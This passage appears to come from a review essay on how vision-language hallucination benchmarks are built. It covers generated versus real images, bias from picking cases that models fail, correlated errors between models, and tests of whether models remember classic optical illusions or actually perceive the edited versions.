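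### Do generated pictures give the same results as photographs?

Wang and colleagues found that models' scores on HaloQuest's generated images correlated almost perfectly with their scores on its photographs (r = 0.97). They concluded that generated images can measure a model's ability accurately.

The result shows that models that do well on one kind of image in HaloQuest tend to do well on the other. Some correlation was to be expected, since generated images are unlikely to measure something entirely different. But the correlation is so high partly because the models range from very weak to fairly strong. Three commercial models scored above 60% on both kinds of image, while none of the 13 untrained open models reached 42% on either. Among those 13 alone, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.92.

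That is still high, but models can still change rank. On generated images, the larger BLIP2 scored 24.8% and the larger MiniGPT4 scored 18.2%. On photographs the order reversed, with BLIP2 at 14.3% and MiniGPT4 at 18.9%. A model's score can also differ between the two image types, as with BEiT-3, which scored 41.2% on generated images and 26.3% on photographs.

More importantly, the correlation doesn't show that results on corner cases carry over to ordinary pictures. People also selected the photographs for being unusual, and the questions for both kinds of image went through the same process. A model that accepts false premises would do badly on both. The correlation is also between total scores, so it doesn't show whether the same kinds of object or question caused the errors on both.

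In a smaller but more direct test, Luo and colleagues remade 45 of ViLP's cartoon-like cases in a more realistic style. Four models scored 1.1 to 4.4 points lower on the stereotype-breaking pictures. Style seems to matter a little, but the realistic pictures were still generated.

### Cases chosen without testing models first

*VISaGE* (Frank and Allaway, 2025) uses photographs of real exceptions, such as cats with three legs. Frank and Allaway started from lists of features that people consider typical, such as lions having manes. They used GPT-3.5 to generate exceptions, rejected the bad ones, added their own and checked photographs from a web search. The benchmark has 1,601 photographs of exceptions and the same number of typical examples. The two researchers checked that the exceptions were real and the photographs were right, but they did not require a case to fool a vision-language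 model.

The questions follow templates, and only the first token of the answer, which should be "yes" or "no", counts. For a photograph of a lioness, one question is "Does this lion have a mane?" Seven of the 11 open models did worse on such questions than on those about typical photographs. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, fell from 90.9% to 53.3%. Replacing "lion" with "lioness" in the question changed the models' accuracy by at most about six points.

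The other four models did better on the exceptions. Molmo, for example, scored 71.9% on the typical photographs and 83.8% on the exceptions. Frank and Allaway speculate that these models notice that a picture is unusual and infer that the question must be about an exception. A bias towards answering "no" would be a simpler explanation, because the correct answer is always "yes" for the typical photographs and "no" for the exceptions. Averaged over both kinds of photograph, LLaVA-NeXT scored 72% and Molmo 78%, which is a much smaller difference than their opposite patterns suggest.

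Frank and Allaway also asked general questions, such as "Do lions have manes?", alongside the same photographs. The answer is "yes" even if the photograph shows a lioness. All 11 models did worse when the photograph showed an exception, and Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 87.4% to 36.5%. The models relied too much on the picture and too little on general knowledge, which is the opposite of the error most of these benchmarks test for.

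*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the five, contains 300 pairs of generated pictures. In each pair, one picture is normal and the other contradicts common sense. A third of the pairs concern the number of things, a third relations (a mouse hunting a cat) and a third attributes (a blue banana). People checked that the anomaly was clear and that the two pictures otherwise matched. As with VISaGE, the checks covered picture quality, not whether models failed.

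One pair shows a chicken with two wings and a chicken with six. Each picture comes with a yes/no question ("Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?") and a multiple-choice question with the options two, four, six and eight. The program that grades the answers only has to extract the chosen option. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Yes/no, normal | Yes/no, altered | Multiple choice, normal | Multiple choice, altered |
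| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.67 | 90.33 | 89.00 | 81.67 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.33 | 75.67 | 94.00 | 64.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.33 | 63.67 | 94.65 | 58.86 |

On average, the eight models in the main comparison scored 16.39 points lower on the altered pictures in the yes/no format and 25.20 points lower in multiple choice. These drops are stronger evidence of a general difficulty than Bingo's 9.4%, because nobody had selected the pictures for fooling these models.

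Chen and colleagues argue that using the same question for both pictures removes the influence of wording. This doesn't remove yes bias, though. In their examples, the correct answer is "yes" for the normal picture and "no" for the altered one, so a model with this bias will seem to rely too much on common sense. A bias towards "no" may explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did better on the altered pictures.

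The multiple-choice results don't have this problem. If errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, a third of them would be the common-sense answer. The actual share was 58% to 86%, depending on the model. Some of the other wrong options may have been easier to reject, but the models' learned priors probably account for much of the difference.

But some of the questions are poor. One asks what is unusual about the hands in a picture, even when the picture is the normal one and the correct answer is that both hands have five fingers. Another asks whether a piece of foam is light or dense, which is hard to judge by sight.

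### How much did people make by hand?

Bingo comes closest to HallusionBench's fully manual approach, while the other four benchmarks divide the work between people and programs.

| Benchmark | Pictures | Questions | Did models' answers affect the selection? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bingo | Researchers collected or altered them | Researchers wrote them | Yes, GPT-4V's failures |
| HaloQuest | People filtered photographs and generated images | Crowdworkers and language models wrote them | Yes, people dropped or rewrote easy questions |
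| ViLP | People picked from generated images | People wrote most of them | Yes, cases had to be hard for models |
| VISaGE | Researchers filtered photographs | Templates, with features and exceptions that people checked | No |
| CDH-Bench | People checked generated images | A fixed yes/no pattern and multiple choice | No |

Writing cases by hand doesn't require choosing ones that models fail, since a person can write a question without knowing how any model will answer it. Programs can also search for failures automatically. A low score on VISaGE or CDH-Bench is easier to interpret than one on Bingo, because a low Bingo score partly reflects the selection of cases that models had failed.

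### Is HallusionBench too narrow?

Luo and colleagues compare ViLP with the half of HallusionBench whose questions a model could answer without the image. They object that that half contains only charts, tables, maps and images of text, and that the official release has "only 50 question pairs".

The count of 50 doesn't match the figures that Guan and colleagues published for HallusionBench. They list 178 questions without an image: 76 about charts, 43 about tables, 32 about maps and 27 about images of text. With the versions that include a picture, this half of the benchmark has 538 questions. Luo and colleagues may have used an earlier release, since one from October 2023 had only 254 questions in total, or they may have counted groups of related questions. With 300 questions, ViLP is about 1.7 times as large as the set of 178, whereas a count of 50 would make it six times as large.

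They are right about the types of image in that half. HallusionBench as a whole is more varied, because the other half includes optical illusions and video frames. ViLP also concentrates on one type of question, with 276 of its 300 questions involving unusual combinations of concepts and only 20 involving shape and 16 texture.

ViLP argues more convincingly that many of HallusionBench's questions depend on facts a model may not know, such as which country won the most medals. ViLP's own questions draw on common knowledge, such as that footballs are round, which almost any model will have learned. ViLP can therefore test whether a picture overrides an expectation without also testing whether the model knows an obscure fact.

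### Why do researchers build cases by hand?

Researchers write cases by hand mainly because ordinary photographs rarely contain the conflicts they want to study. If one photograph in 10,000 showed an animal with an extra leg, a researcher would need about a million photographs to find 100 examples. Chen and colleagues point out that most photographs match common sense, so a model can give the right answer without looking carefully. Their example is an X-ray of a hand with six fingers, where a report of five would miss the abnormality the doctor needs to know about.

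Frank and Allaway acknowledge that VISaGE, which uses real photographs, lacks exceptions that are rare or hard to photograph, such as an owl with insomnia. Generated images avoid this limit, but ViLP's cases cost about $2.50 each, or roughly $2,250 for all 900, excluding labour.

Building a case also lets researchers change one thing at a time, as in HallusionBench's control pairs. This works better when the pictures are otherwise similar. HallusionBench's editors could change only one digit in a chart, but an image generator may change the pose or background along with the intended detail, and VISaGE's lions and lionesses come from different photographs.

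With hand-written cases, people can check each answer before it goes into the benchmark. Even simple labels can be wrong, as the relabelling of POPE showed. ViLP's 98.33% human score suggests that most of its reference answers are correct, although the researchers added some of the participants' answers to the list of accepted synonyms after the test.

Some reference answers are still disputable after checking. One of ViLP's pictures shows the Eiffel Tower among buildings that resemble those around Tiananmen Square, and the question asks which city the tower is in. A model identified the resemblance to Beijing but answered "Paris", on the grounds that the Eiffel Tower is only in Paris. The reference answer is "Beijing", so this counted as an error, even though the model had described the picture correctly.

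## Why might failures on chosen cases not generalise?

In the abstract of the AutoHallusion paper, Wu and colleagues object that failures on hand-crafted corner cases may not generalise. They are more cautious in the introduction, where they call it unclear whether hand-crafted examples are "rare corner cases or indicate general fail patterns".

In both statements, the paper raises this doubt to explain why it generates cases automatically, but it doesn't test it. Its experiments measure how often the generated cases fool five models. They don't check whether a model that fails on HallusionBench fails in the same way on other pictures, or whether other models share those failures.

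They also don't specify whether they mean altered pictures, other models or ordinary images. A rare case can still reveal a general problem. Hardly anyone will ask a model about a map on which Delaware and Arizona have swapped places, but if a model fails because it relies on memorised geography, it could also make errors on an ordinary map, such as one with a border that moved after the model's training.

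### What can a failure show?

HallusionBench lengthened one of two equal yellow lines, and GPT-4V still answered that the lines were the same length. Someone could use this failure to support a claim that such errors can happen, why they happen, or how often they happen, and each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility | GPT-4V can miss a change to a well-known illusion | One clear case, preferably repeated |
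| Cause | It misses the change because it relies on what it remembers about the illusion | Cases that vary the suspected cause and keep the rest the same |
| Frequency | It misjudges lengths in 10% of the pictures that users send | A representative sample of those pictures, or error rates for each type of picture and the share of each type |

The easiest claim to establish is that a failure is possible. In 1983, the psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments on the grounds that they show what can happen, even if it rarely does. Likewise, tests on edited illusions can establish that GPT-4V is capable of missing the edit, whether or not such images are common.

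A claim based on failures in chosen cases only covers the model that failed. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, gives an example from reading-comprehension tests. In 2017, two researchers used a simple algorithm to alter the test questions, and the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39. A system from 2019 scored 69 on the same altered questions. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as a weakness of "current deep learning systems".

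Claims about what causes failures are harder to support, because the same failures usually fit several explanations. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which suggests that all emeralds are green. But these observations also fit the theory that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two theories differ only on emeralds that have not yet been examined.

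GPT-4V may have got the yellow lines wrong because it answers from memory when it recognises a famous illusion, because it is bad at comparing lengths, or because it overlooks small edits in general. Testing it on more edited line illusions would not show which explanation is right. A photograph of two ordinary planks of different lengths would help, because the model should fail there only if it is bad at comparing lengths. This kind of test can work without a representative sample, as long as the cases are chosen to separate the explanations.

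A representative sample matters most when estimating how often something occurs. *The ECOUTER methodology for stakeholder engagement in translational research* gives the example of type-2 diabetes. A health service that wants to know how many patients to expect needs either a sample that resembles the population or the rate in each subgroup, weighted by the subgroup's size.

Using the word "hallucination" for two kinds of failure can hide the need to show that results on one apply to the other. For example, a benchmark might measure hallucination on edited charts, while a hospital worries about hallucination in reports on scans. Reynolds describes a similar gap in law. Vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, but when researchers measured the tools' answers, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

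### How rare cases can mislead about overall performance

A model's overall error rate depends on how often each type of case comes up:

overall error rate = sum over all types of case of (share of cases of that type × error rate on that type)

Suppose that 2% of the questions people ask a model are corner cases and the rest are ordinary. Model A does badly on the corner cases but well on the ordinary ones, while model B performs more evenly across both.

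| Model | Error on corner cases | Error on ordinary cases | Overall error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 5% | 0.02 × 70% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.3% |
| B | 30% | 9% | 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 9% = 9.4% |

Model B would score far higher than model A on a benchmark of corner cases, but A makes a third fewer errors in use. B would make fewer errors overall only if more than one question in 11 were a corner case.

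Mixing in easier questions doesn't solve the problem if the test's makers chose the proportions arbitrarily, because the average error rate depends on those proportions. About 45% of HallusionBench's questions come with an edited image. On a test with 45% corner cases, A would have an error rate of 34% and B of 18%, so B would still seem much better.

The ranking reverses only because A is worse on corner cases and better on ordinary ones. If models that did better on corner cases also did better on ordinary ones, the weights would change the error rates but not the ranking. A later section covers the evidence on whether real models behave like A and B.

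Rare cases can also matter out of proportion to their frequency. Corner cases make up 2% of the questions in the example but cause 22% of A's errors. If an error on a corner case were more than about five times as harmful as an ordinary error, B would become the better choice. That might be true in medicine, as with the X-ray of a six-fingered hand.

The main practical difficulty is that nobody knows how much weight each type of corner case should get. A developer could count the corner cases in a sample of real questions, but would first have to decide which types to count, and any type no one had thought of would get no weight.

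### How choosing failures lowers a score

Weighting can correct for a benchmark that contains too many corner cases, but only if the error rate on those cases is accurate. The rate won't be accurate if the makers kept cases because a model had failed on them.

Suppose two models each fail 10% of 1,000 questions, and their errors are independent. A researcher builds a new test from the 100 questions that the first model failed. The first model scores 0% on this test, while the second fails about 10 of the questions and scores about 90%, even though the two models are equally accurate on the original 1,000.

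Bowman points out that anyone can collect the mistakes of a model, or even of a person, into a test that they would fail. In many language tasks, careful annotators sometimes disagree with the majority, so a researcher could build a test from those disagreements on which a careful person would score zero. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability, and treats comparing models with each other as a largely separate issue.

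In reality, models' errors are not independent. A blurry picture or an ambiguous question can mislead any model, and models that learned from similar data may have similar expectations. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models fail together:

share of questions both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

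Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term, p₁p₂, is the overlap that chance alone would produce. If both models fail 10% of the questions, the formula simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. These are the expected results for the 1,000 questions in the example:

| Correlation between errors | Questions both models fail | First model's score on the 100 kept | Second model's score on the 100 kept |
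| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 32.5 | 0% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 0% | 45% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The more causes of error the models share, the less unfair the test is to the first model. The questions also become more informative, since a question that fools several models probably contains a real difficulty. But the second model's score still underestimates its general ability. With a correlation of 0.25, it fails about a third of the kept questions but only a tenth of the original ones.

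A correlation of 0.25 between two models' errors is realistic, at least for text. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open language models judge whether statements were true, and found a correlation of about that size after correcting for yes bias.

Related models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a Llama model that can read images and a related text-only Llama model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A benchmark that targets one vision-language model may therefore also be especially hard for others built on the same language model. The study also found that more accurate models agree more often on their errors, so a test that targets one leading model could be hard for its competitors too.

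Wu and colleagues saw signs of a selection effect in their own experiments. In some, one model picked an object that would look out of place in a scene, and then either the same model or a different one answered questions about the edited picture. Hallucinations were usually more common when the same model did both.

This problem may apply less to HallusionBench than to Bingo, which deliberately collected GPT-4V's failures. Guan and colleagues describe experts choosing images and writing questions for HallusionBench, but they don't describe discarding questions that a model had answered correctly. GPT-4V also ranked first of 15 models and answered about two thirds of the questions correctly, which would be surprising if the benchmark had targeted it.

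HallusionBench may still reflect a milder kind of selection. Guan and colleagues set out to investigate the language prior, so they probably wrote more questions that would expose it than someone without that aim would have. For HallusionBench, then, the unknown weights are a bigger problem than selection for failure.

### What happens when researchers filter a test with a model?

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of selecting questions on four language benchmarks. The study used an algorithm called AFLite, which removes easy questions over several rounds. Each round trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, using internal representations of the questions from one model, called the adversary. It then removes the questions that enough of the classifiers get right. The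 researchers used each of 18 models as the adversary in turn and tested all 18 on the remaining questions.

One of the benchmarks, MNLI, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. On the questions left after filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%. We'd expect this if models share many causes of error.

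The filtering was also unfair to models built on the same pretrained model as the adversary. They usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Even leaving these cases aside, the rankings varied with the choice of adversary. Phang and colleagues suggest that this could partly be noise. On the hardest versions of MNLI, all the models scored between 35% and 45%, so a few questions could change the order.

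The filter tended to keep questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of these may be difficult but fair, while others may be ambiguous or have the wrong reference answer. Selecting questions that a model failed always risks concentrating the faulty ones. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 questions in the earlier example have wrong reference answers, and the first model answers all 20 correctly. The grader marks those answers as errors, so all 20 end up among the 100 "failures". The share of faulty questions rises from 2% in the original test to 20% in the new one.

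Phang and colleagues also examined ANLI, for which crowdworkers wrote questions to fool a particular model. In the second and third rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored at about chance on these questions, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. A model that lacked the relevant ability should do about as well as guessing, so the lower score suggests that the test contains RoBERTa-Large's own mistakes.

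Phang and colleagues had only a few datasets that people wrote against a model, and they consider that evidence too thin for strong conclusions. Their 18 models are also old and handle only text. Still, the filtering results are good evidence that selecting cases can change models' rankings as well as their absolute scores, so even the comparisons that Bowman sets aside call for care.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting examples that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. One of their reasons is that a new model can rank first just by making different mistakes from the model used to select the examples, because the test leaves out the questions the new model would get wrong. Filtering can also remove whole skills from the test. If the model used for selection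 reads charts well, most chart questions will be dropped, and a later model that reads charts badly will lose few points for it.

### Does a diagnostic test need to be representative?

The main reply to these arguments is that a test can help find faults without resembling everyday use. Guan and colleagues call HallusionBench a "diagnostic suite". Similarly, a doctor can check a reflex by tapping a patient's knee, regardless of how often that happens in everyday life.

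A representative sample can even hide the fault. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* describes a similar argument from medical research. Rothman and colleagues recommended avoiding representative samples and thought it was often better to study several unrepresentative groups, such as different age groups, because pooling them can conceal an effect. In the weighting example, a representative test of 1,000 questions would include only about 20 corner cases. Model A would fail 14 of them and 49 ordinary questions. The total of 63 errors would not show that A fails most corner cases.

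Language researchers had already built tests on this principle. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, took questions from ten existing datasets and made small edits that usually changed the correct answer. An original question and its edited versions form a contrast set. Experts, mostly the dataset's creators, wrote the edits without checking each one against a model, because that would have biased the sets towards one model's quirks.

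One of the ten datasets, NLVR2, asks whether a sentence is true of two photographs. One example sentence says that two chow dogs are face to face in one image. The researchers made this sentence false by changing "two" to "three", changing the dogs to cats, or replacing a photograph with a similar one. LXMERT, one of the best models for this task at the time, scored 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the edited versions, where guessing would score about 50%.

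Gardner and colleagues also measure how often a model gets every version in a set right, which is similar to HallusionBench's accuracy per question pair. LXMERT did this for 30.1% of the sets. The sets had about three versions each, so a model with the same two accuracies and independent errors would get about 29% of them right. The 30.1% figure therefore adds little information beyond the drop in accuracy.

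The drop itself is good evidence of a weakness, because nobody selected the edits for fooling LXMERT. But the edits could have made the questions harder for people too. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four of the text datasets, where people scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited versions, but they didn't report the same check for NLVR2.

Contrast sets are a good precedent for HallusionBench's control pairs, but Gardner and colleagues made them by editing questions from existing tests, and tried to keep the edits close to what those tests already covered. A drop in the score is therefore evidence about a task that researchers had already defined. HallusionBench's experts also chose the original pictures, many of them famous illusions, so lower scores there are evidence about a collection that was unusual even before any editing.

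Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A model that fails has not fully learned the task, but a model that succeeds may not have either, because nobody can write every possible edit.

Bowman and Dahl criticise tests built from models' failures, but they accept expert-written examples for diagnosing specific faults. They object to using these examples as broad benchmarks, because experts tend to write about the problems they already study. They don't consider naturally occurring examples an easy alternative, because for some language tasks these mostly test factual knowledge instead of the skill researchers want to measure.

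Hand-picked cases can show that a failure is possible, and they can show its cause if they separate the competing explanations. They don't justify claims about how often models fail or how models rank in general. Guan and colleagues use HallusionBench for diagnosis, but they also call it a "comprehensive benchmark" and rank 15 models by their scores. From the models' poor results on short sequences of frames, they conclude that existing models "lack true temporal reasoning ability". Those results can show that models confuse some sequences with their reversed versions, but the conclusion covers every sequence a model might see.

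Bowman's proposed rule for reporting failures would prevent some of these problems. Authors would state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current ones, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. For HallusionBench's best-known result, they would report that GPT-4V, a 2023 model that newer ones have long since overtaken, got 31.42% of question pairs right on a test that experts wrote to expose reliance on prior knowledge.

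## Do models misread illusions or remember them?

On HallusionBench's classic illusions, GPT-4V often repeated its answer after the image was edited. Guan and colleagues suggested that it was answering from memory instead of analysing the picture. They thought LLaVA-1.5's problem was limited vision, because it did badly on the originals too. Other researchers have since redrawn the illusions, changed them in controlled steps and varied the questions, so we can check whether the failure persists and whether memory explains it.

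### Illusions where there are none

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) took ten famous illusions and made a version of each without the trick. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equally long lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Ullman's version kept the arrowheads but made one line much longer. The test also included simpler control pictures to check that a model could answer the question at all.

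Eight models answered questions such as "Which is longer, the blue line or the red line?" Ullman scored each answer 1 if it resembled what a person would say and 0 if it didn't. For a real illusion, a model could score 1 by reporting the false appearance or by pointing out the illusion.

The three strongest models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, did well on the real illusions but also treated most of the trick-free versions as illusions. When Ullman added "In the following visual illusion" to the question, they treated nearly all the trick-free versions as illusions. The added words barely changed the other five models' answers, but those models did poorly throughout.

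Unexpectedly, the strongest models also reported illusions in some of the control pictures, which Ullman had not designed to look like illusions. If a model calls two plainly different lines equal even when they have no arrowheads, something other than resemblance to a famous figure may have misled it. The study is small, with one picture of each kind per illusion, and Ullman alone scored the answers.

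In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter version with fixed answer options and 52 human participants. They asked separately what was true of a picture and how it appeared. Their 14 illusions included the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles look unequal because small circles surround one and large circles surround the other. In the "fake" version, the circle that looks larger really is larger.

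GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of the 28 genuine illusions, but for only three of the 21 matching fakes. On 17 of the fakes, it correctly said that one item appeared larger, longer or otherwise different, but wrongly said the two were actually the same. Claude 3.5 made this mistake on 16 of its 17 fakes.

Shinozaki and colleagues then removed the inducers, the parts of a picture that cause an illusion, such as the surrounding circles. GPT-4o got 11 of 21 pictures fully right, so the inducers had probably caused many of its errors. Claude 3.5 got only two of 17 right and made the same mistake as before on the other 15, so its errors on the fakes aren't good evidence that it remembered the illusions. The researchers suggest that models may simply tend to say that two similar figures are the same.

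### How VI-Probe separates the illusion from the change

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, built this kind of control into a larger test called VI-Probe. It covers 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation. For the Ebbinghaus illusion, the main types of picture are:

- **Original illusion:** the two central circles are equal, and the surrounding circles make them look unequal.
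- **Altered illusion:** the surrounding circles are still there, but the central circles really do differ in size.
- **Original control:** the central circles are equal and nothing surrounds them.
- **Altered control:** the central circles differ in size and nothing surrounds them.

A program draws the altered pictures at ten levels of difference, from slight to large. For every picture, a model answers two opposite questions, such as whether the circles are the same size and whether they are different sizes. It gets credit only if both answers are right, so a model that always answers yes would score zero and random guessing would score 25%.

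GPT-5 scored 91.72% on original illusions but only 4.45% on altered ones. That is far below chance, so it was almost always giving answers that would have been right for the original. On controls, its score fell from 96.55% to 52.24%. GPT-5 therefore had trouble reporting the change itself, but had much more trouble when the picture looked like a famous illusion.

Sun and colleagues compare the two drops with an illusion multiplier, R:

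R = |accuracy on original illusions − accuracy on altered illusions| / (|accuracy on original controls − accuracy on altered controls| + 0.001)

The accuracies are fractions between 0 and 1, and the 0.001 prevents division by zero. For GPT-5, R is 0.8727 / 0.4441, or 1.97, which means that the drop was about twice as large with the inducers as without them. These are some of the results, with accuracies in per cent:

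| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 96.55 | 52.24 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52 | 20.90 | 92.07 | 50.17 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 88.97 | 49.17 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.93 | 15.55 | 89.31 | 24.17 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.03 | 23.93 | 88.28 | 19.14 | 0.54 |
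| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52 | 50.66 | 83.79 | 61.55 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41 | 14.07 | 74.48 | 10.72 | 0.13 |

Averaging over original and altered illusions would hide most of this. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both average 48.09%, although one nearly always gave the textbook answer and the other did slightly better on the altered ones. Vo and colleagues found a similar pattern in five models from 2025. On six illusions, the models averaged 50.87% overall, close to chance, but only 23.74% on the altered half.

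### Do different models fail for different reasons?

Sun and colleagues infer that GPT-5's failures come from "memory override", in which a remembered answer replaces what the picture shows. They infer that memory and perception compete in Claude Opus 4.1, with neither fully dominant. They attribute the failures of the Qwen models, especially the Qwen2.5 family, mainly to limited visual processing.

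The evidence that models remember illusions is strongest for GPT-5. Its accuracy on altered illusions stayed between 0% and 5% however much the image was changed, whereas Claude Opus 4.1's rose from about 22% to 40% as the changes grew.

A test with only the inducers supports the same conclusion. The researchers removed the central circles from the Ebbinghaus illusion and asked the usual questions. GPT-5 always answered that the two missing circles were the same size. Claude Opus 4.1 and all the Qwen models never gave the matching pair of answers. The scores are consistent with a test of only about 11 pictures per illusion, and the models had to finish with "yes" or "no", though neither is a good answer about missing circles. Still, the test suggests that the surroundings alone were enough to trigger GPT-5's usual answer.

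The evidence for the other two causes is weaker, because R is hard to interpret on its own. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a very low R partly because it scored only 22.41% on the original illusions, so its accuracy couldn't fall much further. It also gave the same answer to a question and its opposite nearly half the time, so many of its errors may come from misunderstanding the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a low R because its accuracy rose slightly on the altered illusions and the formula ignores the direction of the change.

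The boundary between competition and limited vision is also unclear. Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B have similar R values (1.01 and 0.96), yet Sun and colleagues give them different diagnoses. The control scores are better evidence that Qwen3-VL-32B has trouble with the visual comparison itself, since it got only 24.17% of the altered controls right, compared with 49.17% for Claude Opus 4.1.

Some of the results by strength of change are also puzzling. Sun and colleagues write that GPT-5's accuracy on altered controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the changes grew stronger, although larger changes should be easier to see. They also describe a constant gap of about 62 points between its control and illusion scores, which doesn't fit with a control score that fell to 25%. The average scores are safer to rely on than these curves.

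The same model can also behave differently on different illusions. Qwen3-VL-235B got 99% of the altered Müller-Lyer pictures right but none of the altered Ebbinghaus pictures. Testing it on only one of these illusions would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

*Seeing Is Believing? (2026)*, a benchmark of illusions and strange scenes, also reports a mixture of causes. It concludes from the models' written reasoning that most kinds of error began with a misperception, such as missing a subtle cue. But models sometimes described the picture correctly, then expressed doubt about that description and answered with what is usually true. Written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what caused an answer, but poor vision alone doesn't easily explain these cases.

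### Can a model use what it sees?

If memory is the problem, the information needed for the right answer may already be inside the model. Vo and colleagues found some evidence of this using pictures of animals with an extra leg. Models counted the legs correctly only 2.12% of the time, but a simple classifier could read the leg information from the vision encoders' output with 95.26% accuracy. This shows that the encoders had captured the difference, but not that the language models could have used it. The same may not hold for subtler differences, such as a small difference in the size of two circles.

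Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave Google's Gemini Flash models tools for drawing on VI-Probe's pictures. In one illusion, a background pattern makes straight lines look bent. The models usually drew a straight reference line in the right place. But when the picture had been altered so that the original line really curved away from the reference line, they often still answered that the original line was straight.

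Wang and Wang see this as a failure to draw the right conclusion from visible evidence. The models may instead have located the line without detecting its curve, since placing a reference line requires only the original line's position.

Wang and Wang also suggest why models might have learned the habit. Almost all illusion pictures online are genuine, so "they only look different" is nearly always the right answer during training. This is plausible and would also explain why GPT-5 kept giving that answer, but Wang and Wang didn't examine any training data.

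Sun and colleagues told models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only by "direct visual perception". With this instruction, GPT-5's accuracy on altered size illusions rose from 1.98% to 65.95%. The researchers conclude that the model could detect the differences once it stopped recalling the usual answer.

But GPT-5's accuracy on the original size illusions fell from 98.35% to 14.05%, and its average over both kinds of picture fell from about 50% to 40%. The instruction seems to have switched GPT-5 from mostly answering "same" to mostly answering "different", without making it better at comparing the circles. GPT-5 may also have taken "direct visual perception" as a request to say how the picture looks, in which case "different" would be a sensible answer for an original illusion.

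Editing the pictures worked better. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a competition based on VI-Probe, using the newer Claude Opus 4.6. Without help, the model scored 62.75% on a small sample. For size illusions, the researchers isolated the two shapes, flipped one half of the picture and laid it over the other, so that any difference in size showed as a ring. They also used similar aids for most of the other illusions, added special prompts and took a majority vote over five answers. With these changes, the model scored 98.57% on the original pictures and 82.38% on the altered ones in the full test.

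These aids remove the familiar appearance of the illusion, but they also replace a difficult comparison with an easier one, so the improvement fits both explanations. It does show that building a system around the model can raise its low score on altered illusions.

Methods that don't change the picture can exchange one kind of error for another. *Beyond Shortcuts* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists nine teams' results from the same competition. One team scored 83.33% on original pictures and 34.76% on altered ones, while another scored 63.33% and 67.62%. The overall score is the average of the two, so it doesn't show this difference.

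### Does it matter whether we ask what is true or how it looks?

A person who knows the Müller-Lyer illusion can correctly say both that the lines are equal and that one looks longer, because these statements answer different questions. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested how much this distinction matters for two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

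Watanabe drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions. Each illusion has a normal version, a version with the inducers reversed, and a control without them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the inducers are the arrowheads, and swapping them makes the other line look longer, though both lines stay the same length. Because the drawings are new, they can't be in the training data, though the illusions surely are.

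Each picture came with eight forms of instruction. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, they were:

- a false statement that the line that looks shorter is really the longer one, followed by a question about which looks longer
- a neutral question about which line looks longer
- the same question with a warning not to be fooled by appearances
- a question about which line is actually longer
- a question about appearance that mentions that the picture is an illusion
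- one that also gives the kind of illusion
- one that gives its name
- one that first states that the lines are equal, then asks which looks longer

With three wordings of each instruction and 16 repetitions, and with extended reasoning both on and off for each model, this produced 460,800 answers.

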